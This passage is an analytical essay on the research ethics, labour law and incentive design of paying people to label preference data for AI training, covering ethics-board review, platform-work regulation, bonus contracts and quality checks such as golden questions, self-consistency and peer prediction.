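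Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, are less willing to separate information about people from information that merely comes from them. They point out that labelling the emotion in a text may reveal the labeller's mood, and labelling hate speech may reveal her politics. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a popular crowdwork platform, researchers can also see how long she took over each task. The paper concludes only that crowdworkers' status as human subjects is in some cases a "gray area", although Kaushik and colleagues report it as treating all crowdworkers as human subjects.

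Shmueli and colleagues argue that a Mechanical Turk worker's ID is identifiable private information, because it is permanent and linked to an account that holds her name, email address and bank details. On their view, a researcher who obtains the ID must go to the board under the second part of the definition, which would extend the rules to a great many contributors. Taken literally, the argument seems too broad, since a professor who keeps payroll records for her assistants would also hold identifiable private information about them. Kaushik and colleagues would presumably say that she holds it as an employer. Still, the privacy concern is valid however the work is classified, because Amazon has used the same IDs elsewhere on its site, and a web search for one could lead to the worker's product reviews and sometimes her identity.

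The two papers disagree less in practice than in theory. Shmueli and colleagues expect most language-processing studies to be exempt, and they worry that requiring review for all crowdwork would put universities at a disadvantage to companies. Both papers advise researchers who are unsure whether a study needs review to ask the board.

### When one team collects and another analyses

The first part of the definition applies only when a researcher both gets information by interacting with people and uses or analyses information about them. Kaushik and colleagues show that splitting these jobs between teams can leave nobody with a duty to seek review.

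Some research on crowdworkers has probably already fallen outside ethics review because the work was split between teams. Several teams paid crowdworkers to write questions or sentences, trained models on the results, and released the data with anonymous numbers in place of the workers' IDs. These teams analysed only the text, so they may not have needed review. Another team then used the released data to study the writers, by training models to guess which of them had written a given passage. It never interacted with anyone and the data were anonymous, so it may not have needed review either. If one team had done both jobs, it would have had to go to an ethics board.

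Anonymous numbers protect contributors from some later uses of their data, but they don't affect how the first team treated them. A board that reviewed the whole project could have asked what the contributors were told, what they had to read and how much they earned, but nobody is required to ask when the project is split.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the definition, so that a team would need approval if it collected data from people and planned to publish a dataset that others could use to study them. This would close the gap between teams, but it might cover a lot of ordinary labelling, since almost any dataset that shows which labels came from the same person can be used to study that person's habits. It also wouldn't stop a single team from dividing its project into two applications, one to collect the data and one to analyse the anonymised version. To address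 this, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards review connected studies together. But AI researchers often think of their questions after they have the data, so they would need to go back to the board as their plans changed.

### Three kinds of task

Suppose a university pays people to compare two answers about removing a wine stain, and uses the labels only to train a model. Kaushik and colleagues would consider the contributors staff. Shmueli and colleagues might ask whether the team stored their IDs or recorded their working times. If the researchers later investigated which contributors were careless, the labels would become information about the contributors, and the project would need review.

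Suppose the university asks people whether a chatbot should help a teenager keep a secret from her parents, and records their age and religion. If the researchers analyse how the answers vary with religion, the contributors are clearly human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues give a similar example, in which researchers asked people to write seven truths and seven plausible lies and then analysed how deception varied with age and gender. It is less clear whether contributors are human subjects when a team collects the same opinions only to train a model. University of Washington guidance, quoted by Shmueli and colleagues, suggests that asking what people think about something usually produces information about them. The wording of the task could also matter, because a contributor gives her own attitude when asked "Which answer do you prefer?" but applies someone else's rules when asked "Which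 answer follows our policy?"

The third task is provoking a chatbot into unsafe replies. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a real study in which crowdworkers did this so that the researchers could train a safer model. They think the workers may not have been human subjects, because the data were about the chatbot's failures. But the researchers also built a scheme for classifying the offensive language that people used, and someone could use it to analyze the workers themselves and learn which were most inclined to abuse, or best at it.

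So the rules can exclude the most distressing of the three jobs but cover an anonymous questionnaire that upsets nobody. The definition of research on human subjects depends on what the researchers want to learn. Boards consider how much a task might hurt someone only if the project meets that definition and comes before them. They can use a quicker procedure for studies whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations, but Shmueli and colleagues think that repeatedly reading hateful or violent text may exceed that level. They also note that the regulations require extra safeguards for economically disadvantaged people, which would be relevant to someone who takes this work because she can't pay her rent.

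### How often published papers mention review

Shmueli and colleagues searched the 6,776 papers accepted by three leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Of these, 14 mentioned review by an ethics board or an exemption from it, and 122 discussed payment. Some of those 122 gave only the price per task or the cost of the whole dataset, which isn't enough to work out workers' hourly earnings.

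*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) reports a similar count for NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences. For comparison, it also looks at papers that used Mechanical Turk and appeared in psychology journals or at CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers.

| Papers that used crowdworkers | Number | Mentioned ethics review | Mentioned payment | Mentioned consent |
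|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 15 (10%) | 35 (24%) | 12 (8%) |
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 6 (5%) | 13 (10%) | 4 (3%) |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 28 (42%) | 49 (74%) | 27 (41%) |
| Psychology, 2021 | 268 | 193 (72%) | 173 (65%) | 194 (72%) |

These figures don't show that AI researchers broke the rules, because a team may have obtained approval without mentioning it and, if Kaushik and colleagues are right, many of the projects didn't need it. The comparison with psychology is also uneven, because 95% of the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, while about 70% of the conference papers used people to evaluate something, usually a model's output.

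The comparison is fairer when limited to studies of behaviour, where the contributors are most likely to be human subjects. Ethics review appears in 186 of the 254 such psychology papers (73%), 10 of the 22 at NeurIPS (45%) and none of the nine at ICLR. The AI samples are small, but the gap suggests that the difference in tasks isn't the whole explanation. Hawkins and Mittelstadt suggest that AI researchers may be unsure when the rules apply or have had little training in research ethics.

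In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors for the estimated hourly wage and the total amount they paid contributors, and the share of crowdwork papers that disclosed payment rose from 4 of 34 in 2020 to 26 of 48. The checklist also asked about ethics approval "if applicable", but mentions of ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. Authors who believe that their labellers are staff can skip the ethics question in good faith, but everyone who pays people can report the wage. The wage matters for data quality as well as fairness, because a reader who doesn't know how contributors were paid can't judge whether they had a reason to hurry.

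All these papers predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how researchers have behaved since the market for feedback grew. They also cover only published research, and much of the feedback that companies buy never appears in a paper.

### Companies and the missing reviewer

The Common Rule binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. According to Shmueli and colleagues, almost all American universities apply it to their research on human subjects whoever pays for the work, but it generally doesn't cover research in industry. A company that buys labels with its own money therefore usually doesn't have to consider whether its contributors are human subjects. Some companies may have internal committees that review such projects, but the Common Rule doesn't generally require this.

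Emanuel's defence of high payments doesn't cover most commercial feedback work, because no ethics board has reviewed the risks. The lack of review doesn't by itself make the payments undue.

The gap in ethics review hardly matters when workers compare cleaning tips, because the task is plainly safe. It matters more for red-teaming, where the effects vary between people and build up over weeks, so someone would have to judge how many hours of abusive text are too many. A university board that grants an exemption hasn't made that judgement either.

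Nor can boards guard against low pay, as Largent and Fernandez Lynch would like them to, if the work never comes before them.

### Minimum wages and employment status

Kaushik and colleagues argue that when contributors work for researchers instead of being studied, employment and workplace safety rules should protect their interests. This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on contributors having those protections.

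Many people who train AI aren't protected by minimum-wage laws, because these laws generally cover employees and platforms often class their workers as self-employed. Hawkins and Mittelstadt cite estimates that put average pay on Mechanical Turk at about $3 an hour, far below the US federal minimum, although about three-quarters of its workers were in the United States.

A minimum wage would deal with some exploitation, but it doesn't cap pay, so it wouldn't directly prevent offers that are too attractive. It could help indirectly by making ordinary comparison work a better alternative to those offers.

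### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union has tried to deal with the problem of employment status through its Platform Work Directive, which member states' governments adopted in October 2024. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). The Directive covers online work as well as driving and deliveries. A contributor whose platform sets her rate, monitors her speed and scores her answers would have a good case for being an employee, while a physicist who negotiates her own fee and chooses her own hours might not.

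The Directive also gives people rights against automated management. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about the systems that assign or judge work, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest those decisions. These rights would matter to a contributor who loses her account because software rated her labels as poor.

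Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists those three and Lithuania. About half of the other countries were debating legislation at the start of December. For now, most contributors in the EU still depend on the protections their national law already offered. The Directive does little for people in Kenya or the Philippines who label data for European companies.

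### The ILO's platform convention

A labour treaty could cover people who train AI. On 12 June 2026, the conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on decent work in the platform economy by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling among the kinds of online work the convention covers. The convention requires governments to take measures to classify platform workers correctly, based mainly on how they work and are paid.

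Some of its protections, including collective bargaining and a safe and healthy working environment, apply even to people who really are self-employed. The right to a safe environment comes closest to what an ethics board would provide for red-teaming, because it concerns the danger of the work, whether or not anyone is studying the worker. Whether it leads governments to limit exposure to disturbing text would depend on national rules and inspectors.

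ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. A convention usually takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so this one couldn't be in force before the middle of 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions.

### Voluntary codes

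In the meantime, buyers can follow voluntary codes. The best known for this kind of work comes from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of more than 100 institutions, including technology companies, academic researchers and civil society groups. Under its guidelines, summarised in *Ethics of Data Work* (Yang, Strippel and colleagues, 2025), buyers should pay more than the local living wage, run a pilot first, choose suitable contributors with diverse perspectives, give clear instructions and training that workers have checked, and set up a way for workers and buyers to communicate.

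Several of these steps could improve both consent and data quality. A buyer who runs a pilot can learn how long a task takes and set a piece rate that comes to a decent hourly wage. Contributors who earn enough at a careful pace have less reason to rush. Clear instructions let people know what they are agreeing to and make them more likely to answer the question the developer meant to ask.

Academic codes give less guidance. Yang and colleagues found that scientific associations rarely address paid data work. The Association of Internet Researchers warns that poor pay, often by the task, may affect data quality, but makes no concrete recommendations. NeurIPS goes further and tells researchers in its code to pay at least the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work takes place. That rate can still be much less than a living wage, and the rule gives buyers a reason to look for regions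 where the minimum is low.

Membership in the Partnership on AI is voluntary. Its members include Google and Meta, which buy this work, and Prolific, which supplies it. Projects such as Fairwork, at the Oxford Internet Institute, put outside pressure on platforms by publishing assessments of their pay, conditions and contracts, but a platform can ignore a bad assessment. Even when NeurIPS, which can reject papers, asked for payment details, only slightly more than half of the crowdwork papers included them.

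## Formal models of how pay changes preference labels

Several research teams have modelled what happens to preference labels when contributors rush, and how a developer could use pay to prevent it. Their models show which kinds of carelessness a developer can fix by buying more labels and which kinds get worse, but they can't measure how careless real contributors are.

### Guessing and skimming

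In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues represent a contributor's care as a number, θ (theta), from 0 for no care to 1 for full care. They interpret a lower θ in two ways.

In the guessing version, she reads and judges a comparison with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. If a share p of careful judges would prefer answer A, then

P(she picks A) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

Suppose 80% of careful judges would prefer A, and a labeller judges carefully with probability θ = 0.6 and otherwise tosses a coin. She picks A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to many labels like hers gives a reward gap of ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, when the true gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The gap shrinks by almost half, but A still has the higher reward because coin tosses can pull the observed share towards 50% but not past it.

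In the skimming version, she looks at every comparison but less closely. Here θ multiplies the difference in rewards:

P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r(A) − r(B))))

With θ at 0.6, the gap of 1.39 becomes 0.83, and she picks A 70% of the time. That is close to the 68% of the guessing version, but the two come apart when one answer is obviously better:

| Careful judges who prefer A | She guesses (θ = 0.6) | She skims (θ = 0.6) |
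|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 80% | 68% | 70% |
| 99% | 79% | 94% |
| 99.99% | 80% | 99.6% |

A contributor who guesses gets even the easiest comparisons wrong a fifth of the time. One who skims notices glaring faults but misses subtle ones. Skimming seems to describe a tired professional better than guessing does, and it is much harder to detect with easy test questions.

Either kind of carelessness makes labels less useful. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates the skimming kind with 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%. Reward models did worse as errors increased, but those trained with an ordinary classification method declined less than Bradley-Terry models. So a developer can make up for some random error by changing how it trains the reward model.

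### Why averaging fixes some errors and not others

Now suppose that when the contributor isn't paying attention, she picks the longer answer instead of tossing a coin. Take a pair in which 70% of careful judges would prefer the shorter answer. She picks the shorter answer only when she is careful and prefers it, so with θ at 0.6 the probability is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The true reward gap in favour of the shorter answer is 0.85, but the inferred gap is −0.32, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

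When the longer answer is better, the habit makes her pick it more often than careful judges would. If 70% of them would prefer it, she picks it 82% of the time. Either way, the reward model gives length too much weight.

Suppose the developer collects 101 labels on the first pair, all from contributors like her, and goes with the majority. If contributors toss a coin when they aren't paying attention, each picks the shorter answer with probability 0.62, and the majority is right about 99% of the time. If they pick the longer answer whenever they aren't paying attention, the majority is right only about 5% of the time. In that case, collecting 1,001 labels would make the majority almost always wrong and the developer more confident in it.

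Averaging doesn't fully correct for guessing, either. In the earlier example, the observed share approaches 68% rather than the true 80% as the developer buys more labels. It still favors the right answer, and a developer who somehow knew θ could recover the true share. But the developer would need nearly four times as many labels to be as sure which answer is better as with careful contributors.

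Developers rarely buy 101 labels for one pair, but a reward model combines labels in a similar way when it learns from thousands of different pairs. Labels chosen by coin toss give it no pattern to learn. If labellers favour longer answers, it can learn that very simple pattern, and the next stage of training then pushes the language model towards longer answers because they score well.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent contributors' errors cancel only if they centre on the right answer. The contributors in the length example could live in different countries and never speak to one another, and their labels would still be wrong in the same direction.

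Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on stress. They suggest that people who label under the same distressing conditions may reward answers they would not otherwise choose, and that checks for agreement wouldn't remove the error because the labellers would agree with one another. They propose tests for this hypothesis and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from ranking answers.

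Pay could also be a shared condition of this kind. A low piece rate gives everyone on a project the same reason to look for a quick rule, such as choosing the longer answer, which anyone can spot at a glance. The models can't show whether contributors respond to low pay by guessing, skimming or adopting such a rule. This matters because, of these, only the rule is likely to reverse the developer's conclusions.

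### Paying for care that the buyer can't see

Economists use principal-agent models to study cases where one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work whose quality the principal can't observe directly. In the base-plus-bonus contract that Liu and colleagues study, the agent is a contributor who sees the terms and then chooses how careful to be. She likes money and dislikes effort, and she dislikes each further increase in care more than the last. She takes the job only if she expects to be at least as well off as she would be with her best alternative.

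If she simply chooses between being careful and being careless, she takes care when

bonus × (chance of passing if careful − chance of passing if careless) > cost of the extra effort

Suppose a contributor earns a $5 bonus for getting two golden questions right. She passes 96% of the time if she is careful and 25% of the time if she tosses coins, so care raises her expected bonus by $3.55. If she can pass 90% of the time by skimming, care adds only 30 cents, and she will probably skim.

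In practice she can choose any level of care. A related paper with the same lead author, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, gives the condition for this case. Suppose the bonus is β times the share of checks she passes, p(θ) is her chance of passing each one, and E(θ) is the cost of her effort in dollars. If she cares only about her average pay, she chooses the θ at which

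βp′(θ) = E′(θ)

The left side is the extra pay she expects from being slightly more careful, and the right side is the burden of that extra care. If the left side were larger, she would gain by taking more care.

The base wage doesn't appear in either condition. In these simple models, raising it may change who takes the job, but only the difference in pay between passing and failing makes anyone work more carefully. The models leave out some plausible effects of good pay, such as having more to lose if the platform drops you or feeling that you owe the buyer decent work. Experiments are needed to measure how much these effects matter.

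A weaker check requires a larger bonus. Suppose full care on a batch of comparisons costs a contributor $10 worth of effort, this cost rises with the square of the level of care θ, and the buyer wants θ to be 0.9. If a contributor who answers by coin toss passes half the checks and a fully careful one passes all of them, the bonus β has to be $36. If the fully careful contributor passes only three-quarters because the comparisons are close, β has to be $72.

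In theory the buyer can recover the cost of the larger bonus by cutting the base wage. If the contributor could get $30 elsewhere, the base wage would be about $4 with the good check and −$14 with the weak one, meaning she would have to pay $14 up front for the chance to earn the bonus. Someone who needs the money for rent can't do that, so the buyer has to pay her more than the theory suggests or settle for less careful work.

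The condition about her best alternative does not require the contract to be fair. If she has no other work, the buyer's ideal contract may be exploitative.

### All-or-nothing and proportional bonuses

A buyer who could see effort directly would pay for the care they wanted. Checks are a noisy substitute, since careful contributors sometimes fail them and careless ones sometimes pass. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so a buyer who ties pay to checks has to offer more on average to make up for the risk. More checks per contributor reduce the noise and bring the outcome closer to what the buyer would get by seeing effort directly. How quickly this happens depends on the form of the bonus.

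When the bonus is proportional to the share of checks passed, the buyer's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its original size. When the bonus is all-or-nothing for reaching a pass mark, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and the same increase in checks cuts it only to about 42% of its original size.

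The all-or-nothing bonus does worse because the contributor adjusts her effort to the pass mark. With very few checks, luck plays a large part in whether she passes. As the number of checks grows, the result depends more on how careful she is, so she can relax until she is only slightly above the pass mark and still expect the bonus, though she runs some risk of failing. A proportional bonus has no pass mark, and every check counts equally.

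*How Humans Help LLMs* proves that, under its assumptions, no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/n. If contributors could choose from only a few levels of effort, an all-or-nothing bonus would shrink it exponentially, because the buyer would only have to tell apart people who behave very differently. But effort seems to vary continuously, as the paper assumes.

These rates describe what happens when n is large. They don't give the dollar amounts at stake, and with ten checks either kind of bonus could be cheaper. A pass mark also gives the buyer clearer control over how careful contributors are, an advantage that Liu and colleagues point out in the golden-questions paper and that the rates don't capture. If a contributor cares only about her average pay, the noise adds nothing to the buyer's cost and the form of the bonus hardly matters. That assumption is least plausible for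 someone who is counting on the bonus to pay a bill.

### Golden questions and the Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, because contributors can more easily game a small set. To find comparisons with near-certain answers, they select the pairs for which an existing reward model has the highest confidence. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They suggest that human experts then review the candidates.

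They also ran an experiment with 90 contributors on Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions that looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

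| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven questions: passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven questions: failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed answers | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated accurate contributors from inaccurate ones somewhat better, which makes sense because someone can notice an instruction without weighing the answers. But with 45 people in each group and seven questions per person, a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance.

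The experiment also doesn't show that a bonus improves labels, because everyone in both groups had the same bonus. It tested how well two kinds of check identify good contributors, which is only half of what the principal-agent model requires.

The researchers chose the other seven questions because they had fairly clear answers too. The results are therefore little evidence of how golden questions perform on comparisons where careful people disagree.

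Very easy golden questions are a poor test of contributors who skim rather than guess. The reward model gave both golden questions in this experiment a certainty above 99.99%. In the skimming model, someone with θ at 0.6 would get such a question right 99.6% of the time. A better test would use comparisons that careful people almost always get right and hurried people sometimes miss. Questions with 99% certainty, shown in the earlier table, are closer to this, since the same person would get about one in 17 wrong.

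Using a reward model to create the test is also somewhat circular. If earlier contributors favoured long answers, the reward model may be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer won, and new contributors would then earn bonuses for the same habit. This is a good reason to take the advice about human experts seriously and to include some golden questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

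### Honest minority views

Many buyers have an expert or a senior contributor relabel a sample of the work, and they treat disagreement as a sign of poor quality. For preference labels this can punish honesty. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives a formula for how often a contributor and a checker agree:

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2θ(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Here p is the contributor's chance of preferring answer A when she is careful, and q is the checker's. If both tend to prefer the same answer, the product is positive, and they agree more often when the contributor takes more care. If they tend to prefer different answers, the product is negative, and more care makes them agree less often.

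Suppose the checker prefers the shorter answer 80% of the time on some kind of question. A contributor with the same taste agrees with the checker on 68% of these questions when she is fully careful. Another contributor, equally careful, prefers the shorter answer only 30% of the time. She agrees on 38% of them, less than the 50% she would get by choosing at random. She would agree even more often by working out what the checker likes, but her labels would then reflect her guesses about the checker's taste instead of her own preferences.

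Even when tastes are similar, this method needs a lot of checking. In calculations based on four preference datasets, Liu, Wang and co-authors found that telling a careful contributor from a careless one reasonably well would take 100 to 500 checked labels on three of them, because so many comparisons were close calls. If a contributor produces 1,000 labels a week, the buyer might as well pay the experts to do the labelling, though the experts' labels would need checking too.

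Whether the minority contributor has a fair complaint depends on what the developer wants from her. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses projects that treat contributors as extensions of the designers and have them apply the designers' preferences at scale. It puts InstructGPT in this group, partly because OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In such a project, agreement is the right standard, and a contributor who follows her own taste isn't doing the job as described.

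But if the developer uses the labels as evidence of what the public prefers, the same filter removes the people whose views the developer most needs. The reward model would then make the public's preferences look closer to the researchers' than they are. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on when AI can replace human labellers, argues that on subjective tasks such as spotting offensive language, minority opinions should count when researchers judge the quality of labels. It suggests, for example, giving extra weight to cases where a single person flags a problem that the majority missed.

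Golden questions partly answer the objection. If the buyer tests people only on comparisons that almost everyone agrees about, a contributor can have unusual views on everything else and still earn the bonus. This works well for factual mistakes and gibberish, but less well for questions about safety or politeness, where someone from a small community might sincerely reject a near-consensus.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a related check for unpaid users. Two models known to differ in quality answer the same prompt, and the system treats a preference for the stronger model's answer as a sign that the user judged carefully. The same objection applies, since some people may really prefer the plainer style of a weaker model.

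### Self-consistency checks

*How Humans Help LLMs* offers a more direct reply, which is to compare the contributor with herself. The buyer shows her some of the same pairs twice and counts how often she gives the same label. The chance of a match is

P(same label twice) = 1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

where δ (delta) allows for the fact that even careful people sometimes change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful contributor matches herself 95% of the time, and someone who tosses coins does so 50% of the time. It doesn't matter whether she agrees with anyone else. The method also needs no experts, and in the paper's calculations it generally needed fewer checks than expert review, especially where most comparisons were close calls.

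The formula assumes that careless people choose at random, however. Consider four contributors on questions where the checker prefers the shorter answer 80% of the time:

| Contributor | Agrees with the checker | Agrees with herself |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, same taste as the checker | 68% | 95% |
| Careful, minority taste | 38% | 95% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 20% | 100% |

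The contributor who always picks the longer answer has the highest self-consistency. A bonus for consistency would therefore discourage guessing but encourage quick rules like this one. Averaging labels largely removes the errors caused by guessing, but not those caused by quick rules. Swapping the order of the two answers when they are shown again would catch someone who always picks the first answer, but not someone who always picks the longer one.

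A self-consistency check also can't tell an honest minority from someone trying to steer the model. A contributor who always votes for the answer kinder to her political party will be very consistent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers have designed training methods that remove the incentive to misreport preferences in this way, but these methods involve a trade-off with the quality of the final model.

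A sensible buyer would probably combine both kinds of check. Repeated pairs would catch guessing without penalising unusual tastes, and a few golden questions with good short answers would catch people who judge answers by their length.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people for answers that help predict other people's answers, so it needs neither an expert nor a known right answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) gives the intuition that truthful, informative answers reveal more about the world and so also help predict what other people will say.

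The simplest approach is to pay contributors whenever they agree with each other, but this rewards anyone who always gives the most common answer. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic. Someone who calls every message "not toxic" without reading it will agree with a careful colleague 95% of the time.

Correlated agreement deals with this by subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway. It rewards two contributors for agreeing about the same message and penalises them for giving matching answers about different messages. The person who always says "not toxic" matches her colleague 95% of the time whether the messages are the same or different, so her score is zero. Two people who read carefully and always get it right match 100% of the time on the same message and 90.5% of the time on different ones, so their score is 0.095.

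A careful person with a minority taste still tends to score badly because her answers don't match her colleagues'. Another method, Bayesian truth serum, reduces this problem. Contributors give their own answer and guess how everyone else will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. If contributors expect 15% of people to prefer the blunter answer and 30% do, those who said they preferred it score well despite being in the minority. The drawback is that contributors must answer an extra question for every comparison.

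A more serious problem for peer prediction is that a shared shortcut pays better than careful work if enough people use it. On pairs where careful people split 80 to 20, two careful contributors agree 68% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time across different pairs, and the difference gives them a score of 0.18. Two contributors who both pick the longer answer agree every time on the same pair and 50% of the time across different pairs, for a score of 0.5.

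### Labels copied from a chatbot

Using a chatbot is an even easier shortcut than going by length, and several contributors may well use the same one. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to deal with this. The buyer asks a chatbot to label the same questions, then compares contributors only across questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. If two people are copying that chatbot, their answers match about as often on different questions as on the same question, so their scores fall towards zero. People who use their own judgement still agree in ways that the chatbot's answers don't account for.

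Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers labelled by people from Prolific. Nobody knew which of these people had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheats. Some of the cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen honest contributor would score higher than a randomly chosen cheat. This happened 85% of the time with the new method, compared with 65% to 70% for the alternatives. In the least favourable tenth of the trials, the older methods could fall below the 50% expected by chance, while the new one stayed at around 77%.

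The results are encouraging, but they cover only simple kinds of cheating. Someone who forms her own view and then lets the chatbot overrule it on some questions would be harder to detect. According to the paper, catching such people may require substantial checking against known answers. The older methods can also work better when few people cheat or when those who do use many different chatbots. The method also assumes that human judgement remains the standard. If chatbots become much better than people at a task, what people have in common beyond the chatbot's answer may be a shared mistake that the buyer would be paying for.

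The basic idea is not limited to chatbots. A buyer who suspects that contributors judge answers by length could compare contributors only across pairs in which the longer answer is in the same position. The score for following length would then drop to zero, but this works only if the buyer suspects the right shortcut.

### When an AI suggests the label

Sometimes the buyer supplies the AI. Many labelling platforms show contributors a suggested label and ask them to correct it if necessary. Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying for accuracy works less well in this setting as the AI improves.

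Suppose a contributor can catch any mistake in an AI's suggestion by spending 10 cents' worth of effort checking it. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of submitting a correct label by ten percentage points, so the buyer has to pay at least $1 per correct label to make it worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the buyer has to pay at least $10. Yin and colleagues prove that the buyer's cost rises as the AI becomes more accurate under any payment rule based only on accuracy, although it may rise more slowly under some rules. The proof covers payment based on ordinary golden questions or on agreement between contributors.

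Their solution is for the buyer to plant wrong suggestions in a small, random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects them. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $2, a contributor who checks every task earns an average of 10 cents per task. The buyer's cost is the same, however rarely the AI makes real mistakes. In the model, the contributor knows the share of sentinels in advance but must not be able to tell which tasks they are.

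The method works best for tasks with a right answer, such as checking a sum. A preference comparison can serve as a sentinel only if almost everyone would choose the same response. It is then a golden question with a misleading hint and, like other golden questions, can count an honest minority view as an error.

Planting mistakes also depends on the buyer controlling the AI. If a contributor privately pastes the question into her own chatbot, the buyer can't plant a mistake in the reply. The buyer can add questions that chatbots are known to get wrong, but Yin and colleagues warn that this may make the tasks less representative, and such questions become harder to find as chatbots improve.

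## Experiments on whether payment distorts the decision to take part

The contributors in these models know how burdensome the work will be and accept it only if the pay makes up for that. Critics of high payments doubt that people always weigh offers so calmly, and worry that a large sum distorts their perception of risk. Researchers have tested this with hypothetical offers, laboratory experiments and two real medical trials. None of these studies offered people feedback work, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

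### The interaction test

More people will agree to almost anything if it pays more, so a rise in acceptance is not evidence that money has distorted anyone's judgement. *Do Incentives Unduly Influence Survey Participation?* (Singer and Couper, 2008) argues that researchers should check whether payment changes how strongly risk deters people. Statisticians call such a change an interaction between payment and risk.

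Suppose a platform has mild and disturbing red-teaming work, and offers each kind to 100 contributors at $20 an hour and to another 100 at $60. This is how many accept:

| | $20 an hour | $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mild material | 60 | 80 |
| Disturbing material | 30 | 50 |

The higher rate attracts 20 more people to each kind of work. Disturbing material deters 30 people at either rate, so the higher pay does not make contributors less sensitive to it, and the payment passes the test. If 75 people had accepted the disturbing work at $60, the material would have deterred only five, and Singer and Couper would call the payment an undue influence.

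A payment can pass this test and still lead people to take risks they would otherwise have refused. In the table, 20 people who would have turned down the disturbing work at $20 accept it at $60. Singer and Couper sometimes write as if the absence of an interaction meant that people don't accept greater risks for higher pay, but these 20 people do. Their choices don't count as evidence of distortion under the test because the higher payment also led 20 more people to accept the mild work, where there was little danger to overlook.

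A payment can also fail the test without distorting anyone's judgement. Suppose every contributor would do mild work for at least $15 and disturbing work for at least $50. At $20 they would all accept only the mild work, while at $60 they would accept both. The higher payment would seem to have removed their sensitivity to the material, even though their minimum prices were sensible and did not change. An interaction between payment and risk therefore justifies a closer look but does not prove undue inducement. Finding no interaction is better evidence, at least against the idea that money makes people overlook risk.

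### Imaginary offers

Singer and Couper knew of only two earlier experiments that had used this test, both published in 2004 and both about imaginary medical studies. Scott Halpern and colleagues described a trial of a blood-pressure drug and varied the payment, the side effects and the size of the control group. Bentley and Thacker gave pharmacy students descriptions of studies with different risks and payments. In both experiments, higher pay made people more willing to take part and greater risk made them less willing, with no significant interaction between pay and risk.

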